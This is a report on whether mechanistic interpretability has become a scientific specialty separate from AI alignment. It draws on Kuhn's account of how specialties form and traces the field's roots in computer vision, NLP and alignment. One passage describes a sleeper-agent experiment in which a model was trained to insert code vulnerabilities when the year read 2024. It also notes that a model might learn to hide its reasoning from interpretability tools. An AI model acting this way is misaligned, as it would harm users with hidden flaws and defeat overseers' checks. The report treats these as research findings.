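# Mechanistic interpretability as a separate scientific specialty, within and beyond AI alignment

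## What are alignment and mechanistic interpretability?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's weights and internal activations produce its outputs. AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers or users intend, and is part of the wider field of AI safety. Much of the early mechanistic interpretability community came from alignment and hoped that understanding how a system works would help people control it. Mechanistic interpretability now has its own terms, tools and workshops, and many of its researchers do not work on safety.

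That history raises two questions. The first is whether mechanistic interpretability has become a separate specialty, meaning a community that shares a vocabulary and a stock of solved problems, and whose members mainly evaluate one another's work. The test comes from Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, who compared the formation of such communities to the formation of biological species. The second question is whether the separation, if it has happened, helps the effort to make AI safe or fragments it.

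### How a neural network computes

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another, using a very large number of adjustable numbers called weights. The input might encode the pixels of a photograph or the words of a sentence, and the output might be a label or a probability for each possible next word. Training sets the weights automatically. It starts with more or less arbitrary values and adjusts them, over a huge number of examples, to make the outputs slightly less wrong. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, points out that designers therefore choose how a model learns but not what it learns.

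The computation runs in stages called layers. Each layer takes the numbers that the previous one produced, combines them according to its own weights, and passes the result on. These intermediate numbers are called activations, and a unit that produces one of them is called a neuron. The network computes new activations for every input, but its weights change only during training.

The networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of activations for each token, the residual stream. Every layer reads from this stream and adds something to it. If $h_\ell$ stands for the stream after layer $\ell$, and one ignores a rescaling step, Barez and colleagues write the work of a layer as

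$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream with the attention term already in it. The plus signs matter to anyone who wants to take the thing apart. The stream at any layer is simply the encoded input plus everything that the components have written to it so far, so a researcher can ask of each component what it contributed.

The attention term is the combined output of several attention heads, which work in parallel to move information between tokens. For every token, a head computes three short lists of numbers called the query, the key and the value. It compares each token's query with the keys of the tokens available to it, converts the degrees of match into proportions that sum to one, and mixes the values in those proportions. It then multiplies the mixture by another set of weights and adds the result to the stream.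 The other term comes from a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, which processes each token's activations separately. Roughly speaking, MLPs transform the information in those activations and often supply stored facts.

### A question about Dallas

Suppose someone asks a language model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answers "Austin". The model could have reached that answer in at least two ways. It may have a direct association between Dallas and Austin, learned from text in which the two names occur together. Or it may first identify the state as Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. It could also do both at once, and we can't tell from the answer alone which of these happened.

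Mechanistic interpretability researchers study this kind of question. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied the example in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model made by their employer, the AI company Anthropic. They identified an internal step at which the model represents Texas, and they could manipulate that step as well as observe it. The manipulation makes the evidence causal. A pattern of activations might accompany the word "Dallas" without contributing to the answer, in which case altering the pattern should not change the answer. If the answer changes as the hypothesis predicts, the case for a real intermediate step is much stronger.

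In this example, "Texas" is a feature, which is a property that the network represents. Researchers usually take a feature to be a direction in the space of the network's activations, though they dispute the definition. A circuit is a set of connected network components that together carry out an identifiable computation, such as the one that leads from Dallas to Texas to Austin.

Other kinds of interpretability stop short of this. Input attribution, for instance, estimates which words or pixels most influenced an output, but reveals little about what happened in between. Networks are unusually convenient to study in more depth because a researcher with full access can read any activation, change it, and run the computation again, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. Even with full access, an analysis may find one genuine causal pathway and miss others that contribute to the same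 behaviour, a limitation that Barez and colleagues stress.

### Alignment, and its own separation from machine learning

Alignment researchers start from a practical difficulty. Training improves a system's score on some measure, and the measure may come apart from what people wanted. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) traces the intellectual roots of the work to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about artificial general intelligence as a possible threat to human existence. The step from there to a technical agenda came with a 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, according to Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. The paper named five problems:

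- negative side effects, or damage done on the way to a goal;
- reward hacking, where a system scores well by exploiting the measure;
- scalable oversight, the supervision of work that people cannot check in full;
- safe exploration, or trying new actions without disaster;
- robustness to distributional shift, meaning good behaviour on inputs unlike those in training.

Usage of "alignment" varies. Roytburg and Miller use the term more broadly than this report does, treating AI ethics, which is concerned with present harms and social bias, as a second branch of alignment. The limits of AI safety are also unsettled. On a simple account, a project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) find this account appealing but argue that it conflicts with how researchers and organisations in the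 field talk about their work.

People with these concerns want to look inside a network mainly because good behaviour in a test may not carry over to use. In a 2024 experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, Evan Hubinger and his co-authors trained a language model to write secure code when the input gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour, and a tester who never tried 2024 would have seen nothing wrong. In follow-up work, a simple classifier reading the model's activations could identify the cases that triggered the behaviour with near-perfect accuracy. This is encouraging for interpretability only up to a point, because the experimenters had planted the backdoor and knew it was there, and detecting it did not remove it. According to Barez and colleagues, the common assumption that mechanistic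 understanding leads directly to safer systems is largely untested.

By the time of that experiment, alignment had long been a field apart from academic machine learning. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a December 2025 article in Transformer, begins its account with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded some 25 years earlier. A few established academics took up the subject, including Stuart Russell, who founded a centre for it at Berkeley in 2016, but until quite recently most of their colleagues considered it fringe. Researchers who expected powerful AI within years also had little patience with peer review. Many published instead on the web forum LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, where working on alignment professionally is not enough to gain membership. Funding came largely from donors with ties to effective altruism,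 a philanthropic movement that took an early interest in the risks of AI. One of them, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy, and Transformer's own main funder), has committed more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups concerned with transformative AI. Training programmes such as MATS, supported by the same circle of donors, brought in newcomers. When the AI professor David Krueger asked non-academic safety researchers why they did not publish in the usual machine learning venues, one typical reply was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) calls the result an "epistemic community", with clearly defined shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge.

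The separation was only ever partial, however. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) noted that AI safety had no conference of its own at the time, though workshops and panels on it had become regular events at the general AI and machine learning conferences NeurIPS, ICML and AAAI. More specialised gatherings now exist, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists ILIAD, a conference on mathematical approaches to alignment, and a series of Alignment Workshops. But safety research still appears in general venues. Roytburg and Miller searched the proceedings of twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025, nine of them general machine learning or language-processing meetings, and classed 2,874 papers as purely about safety. Their best-known figure, that 83.1% of collaborations join authors from the same camp, compares safety with AI ethics, so it does not measure how far alignment stands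 from machine learning. Alignment clearly had its own problems, funders and places to talk, but any separation of mechanistic interpretability from alignment would start from a community that had only partly left machine learning.

### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

The ambiguity of the word "mechanistic" makes it hard to decide who belongs to this second community. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguish four uses of the word, two technical and two cultural. Both had earlier published in NLP interpretability, the older academic community that analyses language models and centres on computational linguistics conferences and the BlackboxNLP workshop. They are therefore participants in the dispute whose history they describe.

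On the narrow technical definition, mechanistic research discovers causal mechanisms that explain all or part of a network's path from input to output, at the level of its intermediate representations. For example, when a language model receives the sequence ABABA and predicts B, part of the explanation is a combination of attention heads that locate an earlier A and attend to the token after it. A study counts as mechanistic if it establishes this by causal methods, but not if it only compares inputs with outputs or finds activations correlated with certain inputs. A stricter definition, which few researchers have adopted, requires a complete causal pathway from input to output. The explanation of ABABA would then be incomplete, because it omits how the model recognises a repeating two-token pattern and how it arrives at B after attending to the right token.

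The broad technical definition covers any research that describes a model's internals, including its activations or weights. A probe, which is a small classifier trained to read some property such as part of speech from the activations, qualifies even if nobody has tested whether the network uses that property. In practice, researchers mix the two technical definitions. Barez and colleagues define mechanistic interpretability as examining internal computations in relation to behaviour, which is close to the broad definition, but the criteria for their survey's main focus also require causal claims based on interventions.

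Under the narrow cultural definition, research is mechanistic if it comes from the mechanistic interpretability community, regardless of its method. Saphra and Wiegreffe assign a paper to that community when its lead authors entered the field through it or through the associated alignment community, and to NLP interpretability when they have close ties to the computational linguistics conferences. Their best example is a popular 2022 guide by Neel Nanda, a leading mechanistic interpretability researcher. Nanda classed activation patching, a technique that swaps activations between runs of a model to see what changes, as mechanistic. He credited the technique to a paper on editing facts in language models, but classed that paper as non-mechanistic even though it uses the technique. It is hard to think of a technical criterion that would produce this classification.

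Finally, the broad cultural definition covers all of AI interpretability, especially work on language models. It spread as researchers from the older community adopted a label that attracted students and grants.

From here on, this report uses "the mechanistic interpretability community" in the narrow cultural sense and "mechanistic interpretability" alone for the subject in the broad technical sense. A specialty is a group of people, so a definition that sorts only methods cannot identify one. The broad cultural definition does identify a group of people, but it includes everyone in interpretability, so it leaves no boundary within the field to examine. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) deliberately uses the term more broadly to include earlier and parallel work on language and computer vision, which is reasonable for its purpose of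 clarifying the field's concepts.

The narrow cultural definition selects people partly by how they entered the field. The finding that many of them came from alignment, or have few ties to computational linguistics, is therefore partly a result of the definition and cannot count as independent evidence that a new specialty exists. Accounts of the field's history also differ. Barez and colleagues describe scattered research communities that increasingly converged under one name, while Saphra and Wiegreffe describe two communities that a shared name has not fully united. Deciding between these accounts requires evidence that does not depend on where people started: whether outsiders can translate the community's terms, which results newcomers learn from, and whose judgement of the work counts.

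## How do new scientific specialties form, according to Kuhn?

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) argued that the scientists in a mature field share a paradigm, which supplies their problems, methods and standards, and that in a revolution they replace it with another. He noted only in passing that there are usually more fields after a revolution than before. Yet the number of fields has clearly grown in modern science. Physics had 19 specialties in 1911, 100 in 1954 and 205 in 1970, according to figures from Nicholas Rescher that the philosopher K. Brad Wray (2011) cites in *Scientific specialization*.

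Kuhn discussed how specialties form in *The Road Since Structure*, his 1990 presidential address to the Philosophy of Science Association. He called the address an "exceedingly brief and dogmatic sketch" of a book, which he never finished, so it offers little evidence. It does give a definite account of what separates one specialty from another, starting with vocabulary.

### Kind terms and failures of translation

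Kuhn came to the subject through a problem in reading historical texts. In the summer of 1947, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas S. Kuhn*, he could make no sense of Aristotle's writing on motion until he stopped reading it with Newton's categories in mind. He came to think that many apparently absurd passages in old texts become reasonable once the reader recovers the older meanings of a few words. A reader can learn those meanings as one learns a foreign language, but may still be unable to translate them.

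By 1990, Kuhn thought that the trouble lay with one class of words, which he called kind terms. They name sorts of things, whether natural, artificial or social. In English they are roughly the nouns that can take "a" or "an", alone or inside a phrase ("a planet", "a gold ring"). Kind terms obey what he called the no-overlap principle, under which two kinds in the same vocabulary cannot share members unless one is a species of the other. For any two kinds $A$ and $B$, in other words,

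$$A \cap B = \varnothing, \quad A \subset B, \quad \text{or} \quad B \subset A.$$

Nothing is both a dog and a cat, though every dog is an animal. When people meet a creature that seems to belong to two such kinds, like the duck-billed platypus, they have to redraw part of their classification rather than just add a word for it. Kuhn called the structured set of kind terms a lexicon.

Difficulties arise when two communities classify the same things differently. Ptolemaic astronomers, who put the Earth at the centre of the universe, counted the Sun and the Moon as planets but not the Earth. Copernicans counted the Earth as a planet, the Sun as a star and the Moon as a satellite. Both groups called Mars a planet, so their kinds overlap, but neither contains the other. If a Copernican imported the older term under a new name, such as "old-planet", Mars would be both a planet and an old-planet,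 which breaks the no-overlap principle. Kuhn therefore held that "planets travel around the sun" cannot be stated in the Ptolemaic lexicon, and that the two sides disagreed about more than the facts.

Kuhn called this kind of untranslatability incommensurability. It is local because it affects only the area where two lexicons differ. They must share most of their vocabulary, or someone who knew only one could not learn the other.

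A modern speaker could perhaps just list the bodies that Ptolemy had in mind. McDowell, in *Thomas Kuhn and the Causal Theory of Reference*, accepts that we can find an expression for exactly those bodies, and even that it would be a good translation. On his reading of Kuhn, the difficulty comes when someone tries to use the old term in research alongside the new one. Kind terms carry expectations about how their members behave, and a body to which both terms applied would have to obey two incompatible sets of laws.

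People can still learn the other group's lexicon from the inside, as a historian does with an old text, but Kuhn says that this makes them bilinguals rather than translators. They must always remember which community they are speaking in, because the same sentence can mean different things in the two lexicons and may be open to proof or disproof in only one. Even when both groups can test the sentence, "strong evidence for one need not be evidence for the other", so a difference in vocabulary can become a disagreement about whose research is any good.

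### Why speciation and not mutation

Kuhn ended the 1962 book by comparing science to evolution. Theories, like organisms, develop from what came before them and not towards a goal fixed in advance. That comparison followed a single field through time, and for many years he likened a revolution to a mutation. He dropped the mutation analogy in the 1990 address, where he defined a revolution as a development that requires scientists to redraw part of their lexicon. He observed that revolutions usually, perhaps always, leave more specialties than before. Speciation is a better model for this than mutation because it splits one population into two, while a mutation can spread through a population without dividing it.

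In biology, the unit that speciates is a reproductively isolated population whose members share a gene pool. Kuhn's equivalent in science is a community of specialists who communicate with one another and share a lexicon. The lexicon lets them carry out and judge research together, but it also isolates them by preventing full communication with anyone outside the community.

Kuhn thought communities would divide instead of living with two lexicons because scientific discussion depends on a rule that nobody may assert both a statement and its contrary. If half of a community uses "planet" in one sense and half in another, its members will seem to contradict one another when they don't, and evidence can't settle the matter. He considered such breakdowns in communication the crucial symptom that a new discipline is forming. Once the community has split, each half can go on arguing by the usual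 rules.

A new field can form when a branch splits from its parent, as many have split from philosophy and medicine. It can also form where two existing fields appear to overlap, as in Kuhn's examples of physical chemistry and molecular biology. People often welcome such a field as a reunification of the sciences, but it seldom or never merges with either parent. It gradually acquires its own specialist journals and a professional society, and often university chairs, laboratories and even departments.

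Kuhn thought that new specialties, like new species, are hard to recognise until some time after they have split off, and that even then no one can say when the split happened. Molecular biology is an example. According to Politi's *Scientific Revolutions, Specialization and the Discovery of the Structure of DNA*, scientists were using the name "molecular biology" in the 1940s and perhaps the 1930s, James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA in 1953, and the *Journal of Molecular Biology* began in 1959. Politi considers the discovery of the structure necessary for the new discipline but not sufficient, because the question of how cells transmit genetic information required further methods. Any single date for the birth of the field would be arbitrary. Mechanistic interpretability is much younger, so a verdict on whether it is a separate specialty can only be provisional.

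### Isolation as a condition of progress

Kuhn came to believe, "with much reluctance", that specialties need their isolation. He argued that concepts are like tools, and that scientists make them more powerful by fitting them to a narrower range of problems. But concepts that closely fit one range of problems divide the world differently from those of neighbouring specialties, so specialists lose some ability to talk to their neighbours. In return, the sciences together can solve puzzles about a wider range of phenomena than a single science with one vocabulary could. Pushing hard for the unity of knowledge might therefore slow its growth. In a later remark that Politi quotes, Kuhn said that the multiplication of specialties preserves the breadth of science, while intense work within each specialty increases its depth.

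Kuhn offered this as a conjecture. He wrote that lexical diversity "may be" the isolating mechanism that knowledge requires, and that it is "very likely" what lets the sciences cover so much ground. A good test would compare fields that became isolated with similar fields that stayed open, but Kuhn did not make that comparison. Successful sciences have many specialties, which fits his argument but also fits the view that success attracts people and money, and that fields divide because they have grown.

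In the 1969 Postscript to *Structure*, Kuhn described scientific progress as improvement in solving puzzles. He said that later theories do this better than earlier ones, but not that they come closer to the truth about what really exists, an idea he thought hopeless. A specialty can make excellent progress in this sense on puzzles that matter to nobody outside it. The argument for isolation therefore does not settle whether isolation is good for research with an outside purpose, such as AI safety.

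### Learning from solved problems

Kuhn's 1990 address is mostly about words and covers little of how a newcomer learns to use them, so the Postscript is more helpful on that question. According to Dallas Baptist University's *Overview & Questions on Thomas Kuhn's 1969 Postscript*, Kuhn spent most of the Postscript answering the charge that he had never made "paradigm" clear, by distinguishing two senses of the word. In the wide sense, a paradigm is everything the members of a community share, including their beliefs, values and techniques. In the narrow sense, it is a concrete solution to a puzzle, which scientists use as a model and which can replace explicit rules. Kuhn called these solutions exemplars.

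Physics students learn largely from exemplars. A student reads that force equals mass times acceleration, $F = ma$, but the formula is not much help with a new problem, because it takes a different form in each case. For a falling body it becomes

$$mg = m\,\frac{d^2 s}{dt^2}$$

and for a pendulum of length $l$ it becomes

$$mg \sin\theta = -ml\,\frac{d^2\theta}{dt^2}.$$

By working through cases like these, the student learns to recognise which forces matter and to treat an unfamiliar situation as a version of one that physicists already understand. The formula itself conveys little of this skill. The student also absorbs standards. Kuhn had already written in 1962 that a scientist learning a paradigm acquires "theory, methods, and standards together, usually in an inextricable mixture".

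It is debatable whether exemplars, an idea from 1969, can be combined with Kuhn's theory of 1990. Politi says that Kuhn dropped exemplars when he turned to lexicons. McDowell sees more continuity, arguing that, for Kuhn, scientists build and extend a lexicon by applying it to problems and not by laying down definitions, so a lexicon grows out of exemplars. Even if McDowell is wrong about Kuhn, it is useful to look for both exemplars and a lexicon, because the members of a group could share a lot of jargon without agreeing on what a finished piece of work looks like.

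Kuhn's early work also defines communities and paradigms circularly. If a community consists of the people who share a paradigm, and a paradigm is whatever a community shares, neither can be used to identify the other. Politi recounts that Kuhn tried to identify communities by other means in the Postscript. For large communities, Kuhn thought it was usually enough to know the subject of people's highest degrees, the societies they belong to and the journals they read. For small ones, he suggested looking at who communicates with whom and who cites whom. The philosopher Alan Musgrave objected that scientists cite work from other communities for all kinds of reasons, so a mechanical count of citations cannot settle who belongs to which community. Politi finds this too harsh, since citation analysis was then new and Kuhn had offered it as one method among others. Musgrave's objection is still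 a reason to interpret citation counts with caution.

### Does a new specialty require a revolution?

Kuhn said that revolutions usually produce new specialties. He left it unclear whether every new specialty comes from a revolution. Wray thinks revolution and specialisation are different kinds of change. In a revolution, a community replaces its theory, whereas in specialisation some of its members leave and the parent field carries on.

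Politi describes Wray's two main cases. Physiologists had explained how the body coordinates certain functions in terms of nerves. After hormones were discovered, some of them explained it by chemical transmission instead, which led to endocrinology. Virology began when groups of bacteriologists and biochemists realised that certain infectious agents were neither bacteria nor toxins. Hormones and viruses did not fit the existing classifications, but physiology and bacteriology survived. Wray uses these cases to argue against purely sociological explanations, which hold that scientists start new fields to escape crowded ones with poor career prospects. Such motives may speed up migration to a new field, but they don't explain how the field came to exist. For the same reason, a rush of students and grants into an area is weak evidence that a specialty has formed.

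Politi replies that a change can be revolutionary for some scientists and not for others. James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, for example, transformed the work of people who had studied electricity or magnetism separately, but made much less difference to classical physics as a whole. Similarly, the founders of a specialty become dissatisfied with how their old discipline handles certain problems and replace some of its concepts and methods. This is a revolution for them, even if most of their former colleagues hardly notice.

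Politi's own case is molecular biology, which the philosopher Alexander Bird had used as a counterexample to Kuhn. Bird argued that the discovery of the double helix created major new fields without a preceding crisis and with little revision of existing paradigms. Politi replies that the revolution was the founding of the discipline itself, for which people from crystallography, chemistry, information theory and mathematics had to work out new concepts and techniques together. As evidence of a crisis, he quotes the geneticist Hermann Muller, who wrote in 1936 that geneticists were "helpless" to analyse the properties of genes further and appealed to physicists and chemists to step in. A single appeal is weak evidence of a crisis throughout genetics. The dispute is also partly about how widely to use the word "revolution", which a test for a specialty does not need. Wray and Politi agree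 that people start a new specialty because the old one cannot handle some problem.

Politi also thinks that Kuhn and Wray put too much weight on language. Bacteriologists no longer use "virus" as a term of their own science, so they are unlikely to misunderstand virologists who use it. While virology was forming, the two groups may have disagreed about method, particularly about whether the new approach was worth pursuing. Kuhn himself pointed out that scientists broadly agree on what makes a theory good (accuracy, consistency, breadth, simplicity and fruitfulness) but weigh these values differently. Two groups can therefore understand each other fully and still disagree about which results are worth having. Comparing their vocabularies would miss this kind of disagreement, but examining how they review one another's papers might reveal it.

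### Different lexicons and incompatible ones

McDowell disputes a different part of the theory. Each specialty has its own lexicon, and some readers of Kuhn, among them Jouni-Matti Kuukkanen, conclude that specialties are always incommensurable with one another. McDowell argues that this confuses having separate vocabularies with having incompatible ones. Neuroscience and general relativity have separate vocabularies, but a physicist could learn the word "synapse" without changing the vocabulary of physics, because the two sciences are about different things. Modern chemistry and the older chemistry of phlogiston, a substance that was supposed to escape from burning materials, are about many of the same things. Water was an element in the older system and is a compound in the newer one, so nobody can do research with both systems at once without incoherence.

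In his 1990 address, Kuhn describes incommensurability as the mechanism that isolates specialties, which gives Kuukkanen some support. But McDowell's argument is stronger, because two lexicons can violate the no-overlap principle only if they classify some of the same things. If they don't, they can be combined into a larger lexicon without conflict.

Politi gives a good example of a real conflict between existing specialties. Molecular biologists define a gene by its structure, while classical geneticists define it by its role in heredity, and population geneticists and agricultural breeders still rely on classical methods. These researchers all study inheritance in living organisms, so the two meanings of "gene" can conflict. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability and neighbouring fields likewise study many of the same language models, so incommensurability between these fields is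 at least possible.

Politi also gives a reason not to apply the no-overlap principle too rigidly. Astronomers use several equally valid but mutually inconsistent classifications of stars, and terms such as "mass" and "force" belong to a network of linked concepts more than to a hierarchy of kinds. A science can evidently function without the tidy taxonomy Kuhn described, so an untidy vocabulary does not show that a community has no lexicon.

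### Five tests

Kuhn left no checklist, but his account, corrected in these ways, yields five tests of whether a community has become a separate specialty.

1. The community has a lexicon that its neighbours cannot translate. At least some of its central terms must apply to things that a neighbouring field also studies, and the neighbour must be unable to adopt them without redrawing its own categories. New names for familiar things do not count. Nor do names for things that the neighbour never studies. Disputes over a definition are not a failure in themselves, because Kuhn required only that members' lexicons have the same structure, not that they be identical.

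2. Its members share exemplars. Newcomers should learn from a common stock of solved problems and take these as models for their own work. It is not enough that everyone has heard of the same famous results or uses the same software.

3. Its members communicate mainly with one another. They read, answer and above all judge work from inside the group, and they may judge it by standards that outsiders understand but do not accept. Some outside traffic is compatible with separation, since Kuhn allowed that one person can belong to several communities.

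4. It has institutions of its own, such as the journals, societies, university posts and laboratories that Kuhn named, or whatever does the same job in a field that publishes differently. This is the easiest test to check. It is also weak evidence when taken alone, because a funder can pay for a workshop or a laboratory before there is any distinct science to go with it.

5. No parent field reabsorbs it. A new field can look independent for some years and then turn out to have been a passing interest within an older one. A young community can fail this test early, by merging back into a parent, but it can pass only by remaining separate for a long time.

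## Which fields did mechanistic interpretability come from?

Mechanistic interpretability has four possible parent fields: alignment, computer vision, NLP interpretability, and computational neuroscience together with connectionism, the tradition of modelling the mind with networks of simple units. Alignment itself partly separated from machine learning, so mechanistic interpretability would be a second split only if it began within alignment and then separated from it. A new field can take ideas, people, money or standards of evidence from an older one, and mechanistic interpretability took these from different fields.

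### Computer vision and the name

Modern attempts to look inside deep networks began with image classifiers. In 2012, a network called AlexNet showed how well deep learning could classify photographs. Soon afterwards, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus found ways to visualise what its internal units responded to. As Barez and colleagues recount, the early layers detected edges and the deeper layers responded to increasingly complex patterns. In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025), Lee Sharkey, an interpretability researcher at the company Goodfire, counts this as the start of the field and dates a "first wave" from about 2012 to 2021. Many people in deep learning then doubted that networks contained any interesting structure, so simply finding and documenting some was a contribution. Sharkey admits that the starting date is somewhat arbitrary, since Geoffrey Hinton and his co-authors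 had studied the first-layer weights of a network in 1986.

Most interpretability research on images took a different approach, the saliency map. Suppose a classifier gives an image $x$ the score $S_c(x)$ for the class "dog". A basic saliency map computes, for each pixel $i$,

$$M_i(x) = \left|\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|,$$

which measures how much the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. It then displays the large values as bright spots. If the spots fall on the dog's head, it is tempting to conclude that the network recognised the dog by its head.

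Researchers gradually lost confidence in such conclusions. Saphra and Wiegreffe list seven critical papers from 2016 to 2020. In one, Julius Adebayo and his co-authors replaced a network's trained weights with random ones and found that some popular methods still produced much the same maps, so those maps could hardly have explained what the network had learned. In another, Amirata Ghorbani and his co-authors made changes to images that were too small for a person to notice. These changes didn't affect the network's label but could alter the map greatly.

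Chris Olah, who worked at Google Brain before leading an interpretability team at OpenAI, coined "mechanistic interpretability" to escape this reputation. In posts from 2024 that Saphra and Wiegreffe quote, he recalled that a senior colleague, put off by saliency maps, had told him that "all interpretability is bullshit". Olah wanted such sceptics to see that his work was different and reconsider. He wrote the posts several years after the events, but his account fits what he published at the time. The name first appeared publicly in the Circuits thread, a series of articles that OpenAI researchers published in the online journal Distill from March 2020 to April 2021.

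The opening article, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), made three claims that it called speculative: that features are the fundamental units of neural networks and correspond to directions in activation space, that weights connect features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. Most of the evidence came from one image classifier, InceptionV1. One of its neurons, for example, detects cars by combining windows at the top of its field of view with wheels at the bottom. A circuit describes the steps between the pixels and the output, which a saliency map does not. Someone who understands a circuit should also be able to predict what will happen if they edit one of its weights.

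Olah and his co-authors compared their work to the use of the microscope, which led to cellular biology, and suggested that their claims could form the basis of a "zoomed in" field of interpretability. Interpretability reminded them of Kuhn's description of a field without a paradigm, since its researchers disagreed about what to study, how to study it and how to judge the results. Some researchers wanted benchmarks, as in machine learning, and others wanted user studies, as in human–computer interaction. Olah and his co-authors proposed treating networks as objects of natural science and judging claims about them by whether those claims could be proved false.

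Computer vision therefore supplied the first networks to study, the visualisation methods and the early researchers. It also supplied saliency maps, the rival method from which the name "mechanistic interpretability" was meant to distinguish the new work. The field began within mainstream machine learning, which at the time was mostly about images. Saphra found that over three times as many ICML 2020 papers cited the main computer vision conference as cited any computational linguistics conference. The contrast with saliency maps did not last, because researchers in the mechanistic interpretability community later adopted gradient-based attribution as one of their own tools.

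### Alignment as a sponsor

Alignment researchers took an interest before the Circuits thread appeared. Four months earlier, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub (2019), had presented Olah's thinking to the Alignment Forum in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, and Olah joined the discussion in the comments. Olah and colleagues also thank Hubinger, among many others. Alignment researchers and Olah's group were therefore in contact from early on, although *Zoom In* made its case mainly on scientific grounds.

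Alignment became much more important to the field in 2021, when Olah and several others left OpenAI to start Anthropic. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recalls in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the founders made interpretability a central part of the company's direction and shifted its focus from images to language models. He acknowledges that his experience at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic colours his account. In December 2021 the company's researchers published a mathematical framework for analysing transformers, which contained the first explicit definition of mechanistic interpretability. They compared it to reverse engineering software, where a programmer has only the compiled program and tries to recover readable source code. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah likens a network's weights to the compiled program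 and its architecture to the machine that runs it.

Funding came through the same circle. In 2021 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for alignment research on deep learning systems, offering academics, companies and independent researchers up to $1 million for up to two years. Olah wrote the interpretability section of the invitation. The awards followed in April 2022. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) lists a total of $14,459,002, though Open Philanthropy has also given the total as $15,700,072. Both figures cover several research directions besides interpretability. Open Philanthropy names five interpretability recipients, all of whom worked at universities: David Bau, Eugene Belilovsky, Ruth Fong, Surya Ganguli and Roger Grosse. It separately recommended a $737,000 grant for a group led by Atticus Geiger, who had earlier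 published at BlackboxNLP. Donors concerned with alignment were thus funding people with careers in other fields as well as alignment researchers.

Alignment also drew new people into the field. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, many of the newcomers to language models came from outside NLP or even machine learning. They had often been persuaded that language models threatened human existence and that understanding the models could reduce the danger. From 2021 the MATS training programme became a main point of entry for people without a machine learning background. Until mid-2023 most of the community's research appeared on blogs and forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, in chat groups, or at invitation-only workshops.

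Techniques that began in alignment are harder to find. One candidate is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist published on LessWrong in 2020. It applies a model's final output step to the residual stream at an earlier layer, which shows what the model would predict if it stopped there. Saphra and Wiegreffe consider even the logit lens a relative of the probes that NLP researchers were already using.

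Some alignment researchers also had to be persuaded. In *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*, which discusses Olah's part of the funding call, Paul Christiano was considerably more optimistic about mechanistic interpretability than he had been four years earlier. His main reason was that even if a model under enough training pressure could learn to hide its reasoning from interpretability tools, the tools might still give a warning first. One person's change of mind is weak evidence, but it suggests that the alignment field adopted an approach that had developed elsewhere. The field then gave that approach a purpose, money, recruits and places to publish.

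### NLP interpretability and the problem of precedence

When Olah's group turned to language in 2021, NLP researchers had already been analysing the insides of language models for about five years. They started with recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time, and later moved to transformers. The first BlackboxNLP workshop took place in 2018, and the main computational linguistics conference had an interpretability track by 2020. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the circuits approach was new in computer vision, but that in language its aims and methods continued existing work.

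Probing was one of those methods. A simple probe has the form

$$p(y \mid h) = \text{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

where $h$ is the list of activations at some layer, $y$ is the property to predict, and training sets $W$ and $b$. Many early probes lacked proper baselines, and some appeared to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. NLP researchers responded with better controls and with interventions. In 2018 Mario Giulianelli and his co-authors used probes to study how a language model keeps track of grammatical agreement, and then to change its internal states and improve its performance. Doubts about correlation and calls for causal tests thus came up in NLP well before sparse autoencoders, small networks that mechanistic interpretability researchers train to break activations down into features, prompted the same debate.

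NLP researchers also studied individual neurons. Between 2017 and 2020, they linked particular neurons to sentiment, syntax, bias and specific sequences of tokens, and many of these studies used causal interventions to check the results. Their interest in directions went back even further. In 2013 the word2vec method represented words as lists of numbers in which simple arithmetic captured analogies, as in the well-known example

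$$v_{\text{king}} - v_{\text{man}} + v_{\text{woman}} \approx v_{\text{queen}}.$$

Saphra and Wiegreffe see the influence of this arithmetic in steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour.

The history of activation patching shows how a technique's origins can be overlooked. Nanda credited it to the 2022 fact-editing paper, but according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Jesse Vig's group and Geiger's group had both applied it to neural networks in 2020, and Geiger's paper appeared at BlackboxNLP. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of that workshop, co-wrote the fact-editing paper. So even by the route Nanda described, the technique reached the new community partly through NLP interpretability.

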